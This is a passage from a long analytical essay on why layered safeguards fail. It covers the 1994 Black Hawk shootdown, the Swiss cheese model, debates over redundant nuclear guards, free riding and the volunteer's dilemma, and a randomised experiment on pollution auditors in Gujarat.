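The wingman was a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron, and the lead pilot was a captain, so deference to rank can't explain why the wingman raised no objection. This differs from airline cockpits, where first officers sometimes hesitate to challenge a captain. If anything, the lead pilot had more reason to feel reassured when his own commander didn't object. The wingman, in turn, seems to have relied on the lead pilot's closer look. He told GAO that they should have made another pass, but that he had been comfortable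 with the decision at the time.

Investigators disagreed about how much the reply mattered. The accident board and the officer who brought charges against the wingman both concluded that the reply had reasonably led the lead pilot to believe the wingman had seen two Hinds. A military judge who examined the charges thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which relieved the wingman of the duty to make his own identification. The Air Force dropped the charges and reprimanded the wingman. On either account, the wingman's check did not protect the people in the helicopters, because the lead pilot either relied on a check that had not taken place or went ahead without waiting for it.

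### The officer who could have stopped the attack

The remaining layer was an officer aboard the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, who represented the operation's commanders and had the authority to stop fighters from attacking. Standing orders required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to him, and the rules of engagement were meant to give commanders time to check the facts. The accident board's report quoted a former commander as saying that this officer could not make such decisions, but GAO found that he could and that the board had heard testimony to that effect.

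The pilots never contacted him. He heard them report Hinds and began to wonder whether the Iraqis were setting a trap. He testified that he didn't step in because he thought the pilots had not yet committed to an attack, and he had no idea they would act so fast. The board thought the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. He was waiting for them to ask for guidance, and they could take his silence to mean he had no objection.

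The pilots had no need to hurry. The mission director said they could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the slow helicopters left the zone. But two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes behind them, and the task force's commander believed rivalry between the two groups of pilots made them rush.

This layer had worked a week earlier. The officer then on duty overheard F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft, worked out that it was outside the zone, and told them to stop. They ignored him several times before he ordered them to turn back. He had no more authority than the officer on duty on 14 April, but he used it without waiting for the pilots to ask. The director of operations told the F-15 pilots' representative that the officer's word was final.

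### Snook on diffuse responsibility and drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, had been a victim of friendly fire. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines the shootdown at the level of the individual, the group and the whole organisation. He attributes the AWACS crew's part in it to diffusion of responsibility, and the crew's testimony fits that explanation. According to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, investigators asked the senior director who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, and he answered, "No one is responsible." Another officer said that he didn't know.

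Still, diffusion of responsibility can't be the whole explanation. The students who overheard a seizure in Darley and Latané's experiment knew that somebody needed help. Most of the people controlling the F-15s apparently didn't know that the Black Hawks were in the zone, and the en route controller was wrong about where they were. The crew also gave their answers afterwards, when admitting responsibility could have led to a trial. The Air Force court-martialled only one officer, the senior director, and he was acquitted.

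Snook's other main idea is practical drift, the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. One example was leaving helicopters with the en route controller, which saved two handovers on every short trip and caused no trouble as long as the helicopters stayed near the border. No one had to decide to weaken a safeguard, and the new habit probably looked like an improvement.

Snook attributes the missed handover that day to a faulty computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues doubt this, because crews normally didn't hand helicopters over even when the controllers sat next to each other. If they are right, the safeguard had stopped working long before the terminal broke.

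### Where latent conditions come from

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the best-known theory of such long-standing weaknesses. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes active failures from latent ones. An active failure, usually made by a pilot, driver or control-room operator, does harm at once. A latent failure may do no harm for years, until it combines with an active failure or an unusual situation. Reason later preferred the term latent conditions, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

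In this theory, latent conditions usually start with senior managers, who have to divide money, staff and time between production and safety. Managers can quickly see the fairly predictable results of spending on production, but spending on safety mostly prevents accidents, and nobody can count accidents that didn't happen. Managers therefore tend to favour production when the two conflict. Their decisions then cause practical problems in each department, such as poor training or too few staff, which make mistakes more likely among the people doing the work.

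Training before the shootdown followed a similar pattern. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes the Air Force Secretary as saying in 1993 that missions supporting UN peacekeeping had not required special training programmes and that briefings before each mission were enough. The AWACS crew later arrived in Turkey after only one of the two required simulator sessions. That session used outdated maps and did not list Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft.

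Several other weaknesses had existed long before the crew first flew together. The ages below come from Leveson and colleagues and the GAO. Some are minimums because nobody recorded when the problem began.

| Weakness | How long it had existed by 14 April 1994 | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| The task force abolished the post that coordinated Army and Air Force flights and did not replace it | Up to 31 months (after September 1991) | Fighter pilots did not get the helicopters' plans |
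| Helicopters and fighters could not talk by radio in the fighters' usual mode | At least 6 months (helicopter pilots complained in October 1993) | The helicopter crews could not hear the fighters or identify themselves |
| No one from the helicopter unit attended the weekly scheduling meeting | 3 to 4 months | The Air Force planned without details of Army flights |
| The task force had no F-15 pilot on its staff | Unknown, but the commander had asked for one several times | Weak supervision of the F-15 pilots |
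| AWACS crews did not hand helicopters over inside the zone | Unknown, but already normal practice | The controller for the zone did not follow the Black Hawks |
| Helicopter crews used the outside code inside the zone | Unknown, but already routine | One of their identification signals was wrong |

Reason's account traces latent conditions mainly to managers, which fits some of these conditions better than others. Senior officers abolished the coordinating post and turned down the request for an F-15 pilot, but the handover habit developed among the crews. Explaining that habit also requires something like Snook's concept of drift.

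### How working layers hide a broken one

A latent condition can last for years because the other layers deal with its consequences. The leader of an F-16 squadron had obtained the helicopters' flight plans on his own initiative, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet them. The F-15s did not fly such low missions, and their squadron leader did not do the same. The commander of the whole task force flew with the F-16 squadron, saw the helicopters' flights in its briefings, and assumed that every squadron had them. The F-16 leader's initiative therefore kept the commander, who could have fixed the problem for every squadron, from noticing it.

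A weakened layer can go unnoticed for years. Suppose a set of safeguards faces 1,000 dangerous errors a year. The first layer misses 1% of them, and each of three further layers independently misses 10% of what reaches it. About one error a century gets past all four and causes an accident. If budget cuts then raise the first layer's miss rate to 20%, accidents become 20 times more frequent, but that is still only about one every five years, with an 82% chance of none in the next year. Managers who count accidents would probably see no change. If they counted the errors caught by the second layer, they would see an increase from 9 a year to 180.

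Reason similarly complains that most real organisations collect reports of accidents and injuries, which arrive too late, and that few collect information about the conditions that precede them. He also argues that elaborate defences make a system harder for its operators to understand, because they spend most of their time watching automatic equipment and a single failure rarely has a visible effect. The political scientist Scott Sagan also argued that backups make failures less visible (cited in Bakx, 2010, *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*).

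The people closest to a gap may still notice it. In October 1993, the Black Hawk pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them unacceptably often, and said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters. These incidents were equivalent to the 180 errors in the example, because fighters had repeatedly treated friendly helicopters as possible targets and something had stopped them from firing each time. The Army helicopters got new radios only after the shootdown.

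### The Swiss cheese model and its critics

Reason's theory is famous mainly for its picture of safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. An early version dates from 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added holes. Reason (2000) presented a simpler version to doctors in the *British Medical Journal*. The holes in each slice are the safeguard's weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Reason urged doctors to look at the conditions in which people work instead of blaming individuals for carelessness.

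Critics object that the Swiss cheese model doesn't explain how the holes arise or why they line up. If the holes were scattered at random, the model would say little more than that the failure probabilities of independent layers multiply. In the shootdown, poor coordination between the Army and the Air Force made holes in several slices at once. The F-15 pilots didn't get the helicopters' plans, the two sides couldn't talk to each other, and the helicopter crews kept using the wrong code. The model doesn't rule out a common cause like this, but it gives readers no reason to look for one.

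Some failures also come from how the layers interact. The Black Hawks stayed on the en route radio frequency partly as a safety measure, because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Standing orders required F-15 pilots to switch off the anti-jamming mode when talking to certain types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not on the list. Each arrangement made sense to the people who made it, but together they left the two crews unable to speak to each other. Leveson and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether the whole organisation kept control of a hazard, and whether its parts still worked together as they changed.

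The objection about hindsight is harder to answer. After any accident, investigators can find an earlier decision that somebody might have made differently and call it a hole. An Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes in the shootdown, but nobody searched an uneventful day over Iraq as thoroughly. Even on airline flights that landed safely, Berman, working alone, saw an average of 15 deviations.

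The same problem affects Reason's figures from the nuclear industry. In 180 significant events at power plants, analysts identified 387 root causes and traced only about 8% of them to operators. That supports his argument that operators are rarely the main source of trouble. However, the share depends on how far back the analysts looked, because a manager wrote the procedure or approved the training behind almost every operator's mistake.

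Reason's 1990 paper already admitted that the terms were "unacceptably vague" and that the idea would fail if people could find latent failures only after an accident. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) defends the model, arguing that critics often attack the simplified picture and overlook the fuller models behind it, which trace how managers' decisions affect the people doing the work. It also points to the model's continued use in high-risk industries. The first argument is fair, but continued use shows that practitioners find the model helpful, not that they can predict accidents with it.

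A better test is whether anyone had identified the weaknesses before 14 April, and people had identified some of them. The helicopter pilots had complained about the radios, and the commander had asked for an F-15 pilot on his staff. Officers had also held a safety meeting about near-collisions and other lapses some weeks before the shootdown. But nobody seems to have noticed that the training pictures lacked the fuel tanks. The weaknesses that people did notice support Reason's claim that latent conditions can be found in advance, though the evidence would be stronger if someone had also counted the similar complaints that never led to an accident.

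### What one accident can show

The shootdown is good evidence of how layered defences can fail. Layers run by different units can fail together, and each operator can treat another's layer as the real protection. Headquarters counted on the controllers, the controllers counted on one another, and the command officer and the pilots each expected the other to speak up.

The shootdown is very poor evidence of how often such safeguards fail. Before the accident, the operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident, with several of the same weaknesses in place for part of that time. That record didn't prove the safeguards were sound, because even if the true rate had been one major accident every 17,000 hours, there would still have been about a 5% chance of reaching 50,000 hours without one. The shootdown doesn't prove they were bad either because, like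 the airline accident files, it leaves out the mistakes the safeguards caught.

One case can't show which weakness mattered most. GAO thought it difficult to say whether the outcome would have changed if the pilots had contacted the command officer. Later flights can't settle the question because the military changed so much at once. Beginning the day after the shootdown, commanders put helicopter flight times on the schedule, tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters, required a spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode IV signal worked, and had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades.

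## Adding guards at nuclear sites, and the incentive to rely on others

After the shootdown, commanders added new checks to the ones that had failed. American nuclear sites responded similarly to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by bringing in more guards, and experts told Congress that they needed still more. Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could backfire. A new guard might help the attackers, each guard might rely on the others, or managers might feel safe enough to take bigger risks.

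### When a backup causes the failure

Sagan used jet engines to show how a backup can do harm, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep an airliner flying when the others stop, but it can also destroy the aircraft by catching fire or blowing up. Sagan assumed, for illustration, that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. If each engine also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, an aircraft with one engine would crash on 10 flights in 10,000, an aircraft with two on 8, and an aircraft with three on 12.

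A third engine can do harm even if an engine failure rarely disables the others. If only 1% of failures disabled every engine, adding a second engine would cut crashes from 10 in 10,000 flights to about 0.21, but adding a third would raise them to 0.30. Two reliable engines will hardly ever both stop on the same flight, so a third would prevent few crashes but add its own risk of fire. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis for its 777 and found that, with modern engines, two would carry a lower risk of serious accidents than three or more.

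At a nuclear site, the equivalent of an engine fire is a guard who works for the attackers. If one recruit in 100 would do so, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has about an 18% chance. Guards do steal from places they protect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. That figure doesn't show how likely any one guard is to steal, or whether larger forces have more thefts.

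A backup can sometimes cause a failure in a way nobody foresees. In a 2009 Arms Control Wonk post, also called *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Geoff Forden retells an example from Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. The United States relied on a radar base at Thule, in Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. Commanders kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead so that, if the base went silent, they could tell whether an attack had destroyed it or the communications line had failed. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the base. If the bomber had hit the base, the backup itself would have caused the silence, and commanders might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun.

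### Shirking and overcompensation

Sagan called the loss of effort that comes from relying on others "social shirking". He thought safety engineers rarely considered it because their theory of redundancy came from machines. He was writing before the Berlin experiments measured this loss directly, and nobody had published measurements for guards.

Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes the risk seem smaller. Sagan cites research finding that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, and the second was meant to keep the seal if hot gas burned past the first.

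The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster, warned that cold weather might stop the first ring from sealing in time. The company's four senior managers supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them about the second ring. But the cold had made both rings less resilient, and both failed.

The official inquiry into the decision instead emphasised pressure to launch on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers were following NASA's normal rules, under which the engineers lacked the data to justify a delay. Sagan replied that this doesn't explain why nobody asked for more time to collect the data. The managers' change of mind is good evidence that they relied on the second ring, although pressure to launch may also have made them readier to trust it. Their confidence was misplaced because the two rings' failures were strongly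 correlated in cold weather.

### How many guards are too many

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) is a reply to Sagan, published in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. Much of the reply concerns a calculation Sagan used to illustrate shirking. In it, a guard working alone has a 75% chance of defeating an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If one guard is enough to defeat the attack, the force's chance of success follows Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one bystander helps.

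With two guards, each has a 60% chance of succeeding. Both fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair succeeds 84% of the time. Adding a third guard lowers each one's chance to 45% and the group's to 83%. A group of five does worse than a single guard.

Bunn showed that the result depends heavily on the assumption that each new guard subtracts a fixed 15 points from every guard's effectiveness. Those 15 points are a fifth of the first guard's effectiveness when working alone, but half of each guard's effectiveness when there are four. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's current effectiveness by 15%, effectiveness falls much more slowly. The last two columns of the table apply Bunn's alternative assumptions.

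| Guards | Each guard, Sagan's assumption | Whole force, Sagan's assumption | Whole force, 15% proportional loss | Whole force, 5% proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With a proportional loss of 15%, the total peaks at five guards and then declines slowly, to about 70% with 15 guards. Bunn considers a proportional loss more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't think that six guards are useless. This is weak evidence, since Sagan argues that such people overlook shirking. The shouting experiment gives a better reason. The first imagined partner reduced effort by about as much as Sagan assumed a second guard would, but the next four reduced it much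 less, which doesn't suggest that effort keeps falling to zero.

Extra guards could make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants told the Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, that they would probably run away from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they thought they could win. Bunn illustrates this with a model in which a lone guard has a 10% chance of success, and each guard's chance grows by a fifth with every colleague added, up to ten guards. Nine guards are then almost certain to succeed, although each has a 43% chance individually.

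A larger force can also cope better with a traitor. If three attackers face five guards and one guard changes sides, the fight is four against four. With 20 guards, it is 19 against four. Having more guards can also make it possible to require at least two people for every critical job, as the United States does for handling nuclear weapons.

Bunn thought Sagan's worries had some basis, and added others. Managers who need more guards quickly may make existing guards work longer hours, cut back on training and background checks, or hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all of this was happening at some American plants after regulators ordered tighter security. Bunn concluded that guard numbers need careful thought, but that Sagan had not shown that more guards would fail to help, as Sagan himself had acknowledged.

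The formula also treats each guard as a complete substitute for the others, a problem that changing the 15% can't fix. One guard can't fight off a team of attackers. Bunn points out that a force able to defeat three attackers may be far too small for ten, so a site may need more guards to withstand a larger attack rather than to improve its odds against a small one. Apostolakis went further in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), arguing that redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, has little relevance to nuclear security. This criticism is strongest when guards have to fight. Guards who watch a fence or a row of screens are closer to substitutes, because one of them can raise the alarm alone.

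American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with weapons similar to those used in laser tag. Bunn suggested using these exercises to test how performance changes with the size of the guard force, and letting outsiders design the tests, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. The exercises would reveal more about how well guards fight than about how closely they watch on an ordinary night, because guards know when a mock attack will take place.

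### Simulating Sagan's argument

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) had no data on real guards, so it tested Sagan's argument with a computer simulation. Simulated managers hire guards until security seems good enough, which works if nothing else changes. Ghaffarzadegan then added each of Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two of them. Insiders made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted guards and made the damage from insiders worse, but did not reduce security by itself. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself either, but it brought the system to a point where insiders could easily do harm.

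These results depend on the model's equations, which Ghaffarzadegan published with an earlier conference version. Without infiltrators, the site needs 10 guards, and its managers can properly supervise 10. As the force outgrows that limit, infiltration becomes much more likely, and each infiltrator adds ten times the terrorists' original strength. Growing from 10 guards to 12 raises the expected number of infiltrators from 0.005 to 0.12, which raises the number of guards the site needs from 10.5 to 22. Given such steep assumptions, it is unsurprising that security falls.

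The result for shirking also follows from an assumption, that each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when the force is 20% larger than necessary but never drops below 55%. Twelve guards are then worth only 8.4 fully effective ones, fewer than the original ten, while 20 are worth 11. Managers who keep hiring therefore eventually reach the protection they need, but with nearly twice as many guards. Ghaffarzadegan says that other formulas give the same overall pattern as long as effectiveness doesn't approach zero, but in Sagan's calculation it does.

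In the simulation of overcompensation, managers opened additional risky facilities whenever security seemed adequate. Making the terrorists weaker only delayed the fall in security, because the managers expanded until even a weak enemy was a threat. The remedy that worked was to increase the managers' capacity to supervise guards along with the number of guards. The simulation shows under what assumptions Sagan's mechanisms could produce the effects he feared, but not whether they do so at real sites.

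### Free riding between organisations

Free riding means spending less on protection because others' spending also protects you. Unlike a guard who shirks without deciding to, an organisation may free ride after working out that a check costs more than it saves, because somebody else's check already prevents most of the loss. This can happen even if everyone involved is attentive and well informed.

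*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, analyses this problem for computer systems that depend on several people's work. It compares three ways in which effort can combine, using the example of city walls. If the defence depends on the total work that goes into one wall, one builder can make up for another. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest part, only the least effort matters. If there are several walls and attackers must cross them all, only the highest may matter.

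Varian calls these cases total effort, weakest link and best shot. In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work, and everyone else free rides. If everyone is identical, adding people doesn't change the total effort, although the best amount for the group keeps growing. In the weakest-link case, the person with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level of effort for everybody, since extra effort by the others is wasted.

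Layers that every misuser has to pass resemble the total-effort case, because a low miss rate in one layer can compensate for a high miss rate in another. But if a misuser needs only one of several suppliers to agree, the suppliers are in the weakest-link case. Adding another supplier then doesn't reduce the risk of misuse, and increases it if the new supplier is careless.

How far people cut back also depends on how much more effort each further improvement in checking takes. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team in which each member watches for the same error and all are punished if everyone misses it. Each member's miss rate rises as the team grows, but the team's miss rate may not. Suppose a member has halved their miss rate and wants to halve it again. If the second halving takes more effort than the first, a larger team is safer. If it takes less, a larger team can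 be less safe. If it takes the same effort, the team's miss rate stays constant however many people join, for the same reason that a better first layer did not reduce the remaining errors in Lijo's calculation.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Often the choice is whether to check at all. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, describes a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide something that benefits everyone, but volunteers benefit less than the others. Each player would rather someone else volunteered, but if nobody does, they all lose. Diekmann linked this outcome to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané described.

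Suppose several organisations can each run a check that catches 90% of misuse attempts. Running it costs 20, and if an attempt gets past everyone, each organisation loses 100. If nobody else checks, an organisation's own check cuts its expected loss from 100 to 10, which is well worth the 20 it costs. If one other organisation already checks, the expected loss is 10, and a second check cuts it to 1. That saves only 9, less than the check costs, so the second organisation does better to skip it.

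One stable outcome is that exactly one organisation checks. It loses 30 on average, including losses from the attempts it misses, and the others lose 10 each. No organisation can do better by changing only its own decision, and the total miss rate is 10% however many organisations there are. But each organisation would prefer another to check, so they need some way to decide which one will.

If they can't see each other's choices or make an agreement, they may all use the same mixed strategy, meaning that each checks with the same probability. *Let George Do It* notes that the volunteer's dilemma has only one equilibrium of this kind. To find it here, let m be one organisation's miss rate, counting the attempts it never checks. The other n − 1 organisations all miss an attempt with probability mⁿ⁻¹, so a further check is worth 90 × mⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium this must equal the cost of 20. If it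 were worth more, everyone would check, and if it were worth less, nobody would. Solving for m and multiplying the n miss rates together gives

total miss rate = mⁿ = (20/90)^(n/(n−1))

The formula applies to two or more organisations. One organisation alone always checks and misses 10%.

| Organisations | Chance that each one checks | Total miss rate | Total miss rate if all checked |
|---|---|---|---|
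| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 86% | about 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 59% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 35% | about 15% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 17% | about 19% | almost 0% |

Adding a second organisation halves the miss rate, but adding a third raises it above the rate for one. With three, there is a 7% chance that nobody checks, which accounts for most of the misses. As more organisations join, the miss rate approaches 22%, over twice that of a single organisation that knows it is alone.

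The organisations don't even save money by relying on each other in this way. Each loses about 22 on average, whether there are two of them or ten. If two organisations both checked every time, each would lose only 21, but they don't because either could then cut its own loss to 10 by stopping. With three organisations, a second check would cost 20 and save the group 27, but the organisation that ran it would save only 9 itself.

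### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that all the organisations lose the same amount, that nobody is legally liable, and that they cannot coordinate. It also assumes that their checks miss different attempts only by chance and that an attempt is certain to come. If only one customer in 1,000 is a misuser, the loss from a missed attempt must be about 1,000 times larger to justify a check that costs 20 per customer. If losses are unequal, an organisation with far more at stake may check regardless of what the others do, while one that would lose less than about 22 wouldn't check even if it were alone. When a misuse mainly harms the public, an organisation's own loss could easily be that small compared with the total damage.

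Letting organisations see each other's choices doesn't necessarily help. If one of two organisations publicly skips the check, the other's best response is to run it, and the miss rate is 10% instead of about 5%. Varian finds that in the total-effort case, reliability is never higher, and sometimes lower, when one party moves first and the other sees its choice, because the first can commit to free riding. To limit this, Varian suggests having the party with less to gain relative to its costs move first.

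Theorists have found that larger groups do worse in many versions of the volunteer's dilemma. Peña and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Population Biology*, note that when one volunteer is enough, both the share of people who volunteer and the group's chance of success fall as the group grows. Different assumptions can change this result. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), volunteers share the work, and the burden on each falls steeply as more join. If that burden is low enough to begin with, larger groups can be more likely to succeed. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, assumes that people dislike not knowing the odds. Under that assumption, adding members to a small group may lower the chance that anyone volunteers, but in larger groups some people always do.

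People in experiments don't follow the mixed strategy very closely either. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once in groups of 3 to about 100. The theory predicts that each person will volunteer less often as the group grows or as volunteering becomes more expensive. In the experiment, a higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering did not fall steadily with group size. The calculation is therefore more useful for explaining why organisations might rely on each other than for predicting how often attempts will get through. Unlike players in a single game, companies also deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

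### Fines and a duty to check

Varian's remedy in the total-effort case is to make the party that can prevent a failure at the lowest cost also pay for the others' losses. The organisations in the example all have the same costs, so a simple version is to fine each one the amount the others lose. With three organisations, each would pay a fine of 200 on top of its own loss of 100 whenever an attempt got through. A check would then be worth 270 if nobody else checked and 27 if one other did. With the same kind of mixed strategy, each organisation would check 81% of the time instead of 59%, and the total miss rate would fall from 10.5% to about 2%.

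Varian recommends a standard of due care for the weakest-link case, so that only those who fell short of it pay after a failure. In the example, this could mean fining an organisation only if it had skipped the check and an attempt got through. With two organisations, a fine of more than 110 is enough to make both check every time. With three it has to exceed 1,910, and with four, 19,910. The other layers stop nearly all the attempts that would have exposed an organisation that skipped the check, so the fine must grow roughly tenfold with each new layer and may soon exceed what a company can pay.

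A duty to check avoids this problem if regulators penalise a skipped check whether or not harm follows. If inspectors discover every skipped check, the fine needs to be only slightly more than the 20 saved by skipping, however many other organisations there are. If they discover one in ten, it needs to be slightly more than 200. Everyone then checks, and three organisations together miss 0.1% of attempts. Some legal duties already hold each organisation responsible for its own check even if another has done one.

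The 0.1% figure still depends on every check catching 90% of what reaches it. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm from records that a check took place than to find out whether it was done well, and an organisation that has to check but gains little from it has a strong incentive to do the minimum. Hospitals already have this problem with nurses who sign for double-checks without completing every step.

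## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and customer checks at banks

A legal duty to check does little good if the checker gains by doing it badly. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had this problem. A 1996 court order required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. The researchers worked with the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, on a two-year experiment that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

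### How factories hired their auditors

An audit team visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler fumes, and sent its report to both the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. If a factory broke the pollution limits, the regulator could close it or cut off its electricity and water. In the year before the study, it disconnected about one in ten of the factories involved.

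But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, and people in the trade told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Taking all the required measurements at a textile factory cost around 40,000, so evidently many auditors were not taking them all. The regulator distrusted the reports so much that it barely reviewed them.

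### Four changes at 233 factories

The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to the new rules and kept the other 240 under the old ones.

Factories in the new system had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random. The auditor's fee of 45,000 rupees came from a central pool and did not depend on the results. It covered proper measurements and left a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that their readings might be checked but not when. The colleges held a different type of certificate and could not audit these factories, so they were not competing with the auditors for clients.

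In the second year, the researchers also began paying auditors for accuracy, judged by how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000.

Late that year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers an independent measure of how much each group of auditors was misreporting.

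### False reports

The misreporting was most blatant for soot and dust from boilers. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. A reading just under the limit kept the factory out of trouble and probably attracted less attention than a very low one.

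Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The published averages also give a rough estimate of how many violations auditors missed. Under the old system, about 44% of the repeat readings were over the limit, and auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as within it, so they missed about 65% of violations. Under the new system they missed about 14%. This calculation assumes that the repeat measurements were correct and that auditors rarely reported a clean factory as a dirty one.

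Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and nine had done so in the first. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest or more skilled auditors. Nurses and pilots usually miss errors they would like to catch, but these auditors could measure pollution well and had a financial reason not to report it. Better training or a different measuring method would not have removed that reason.

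### Pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution could easily have been due to chance.

Part of the effect came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same factories had broken the limits before.

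The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The factories that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters, probably because of how the regulator set penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for pollution below one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a factory expected the regulator to act on them.

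The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Which change did the work

The experiment can't show which change made auditors more honest, because every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and a fee that covered the work, all at once. Auditors might have become more honest because factories could no longer replace them, because they feared a repeat visit, or because the fee was high enough to do the work properly. The results would look the same in each case. Testing the four changes separately and in every combination would have required 16 groups, with only about 30 factories in each.

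Duflo and colleagues doubt that the changes would have worked well one at a time. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take a higher fee and carry on as before. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat measurements. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

Pay for accuracy started a year after the other changes, so there is some evidence about its separate effect. When it began, reported pollution at factories in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. But the researchers also showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been, to explain how the new pay would work. That feedback may have made a difference by itself, since the promise of individual feedback was enough to restore people's effort in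 the Berlin experiments.

Under the old system, factories chose and paid their auditors. Even so, auditors who had recently had one of these factories rechecked by surprise went on to report more accurately at others under the same system. The researchers call this evidence tentative. If it is right, unannounced rechecks can help even when nobody is willing to change who hires the auditor.

### When one bank relies on another firm's check

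A bank's new customer has often already passed a check somewhere else. Laws against money laundering require the bank to verify who the customer is, find out who really owns a company that wants an account, and understand what the account is for. If a stockbroker introduces a client to a bank, the bank can repeat this work or rely on the stockbroker's checks.

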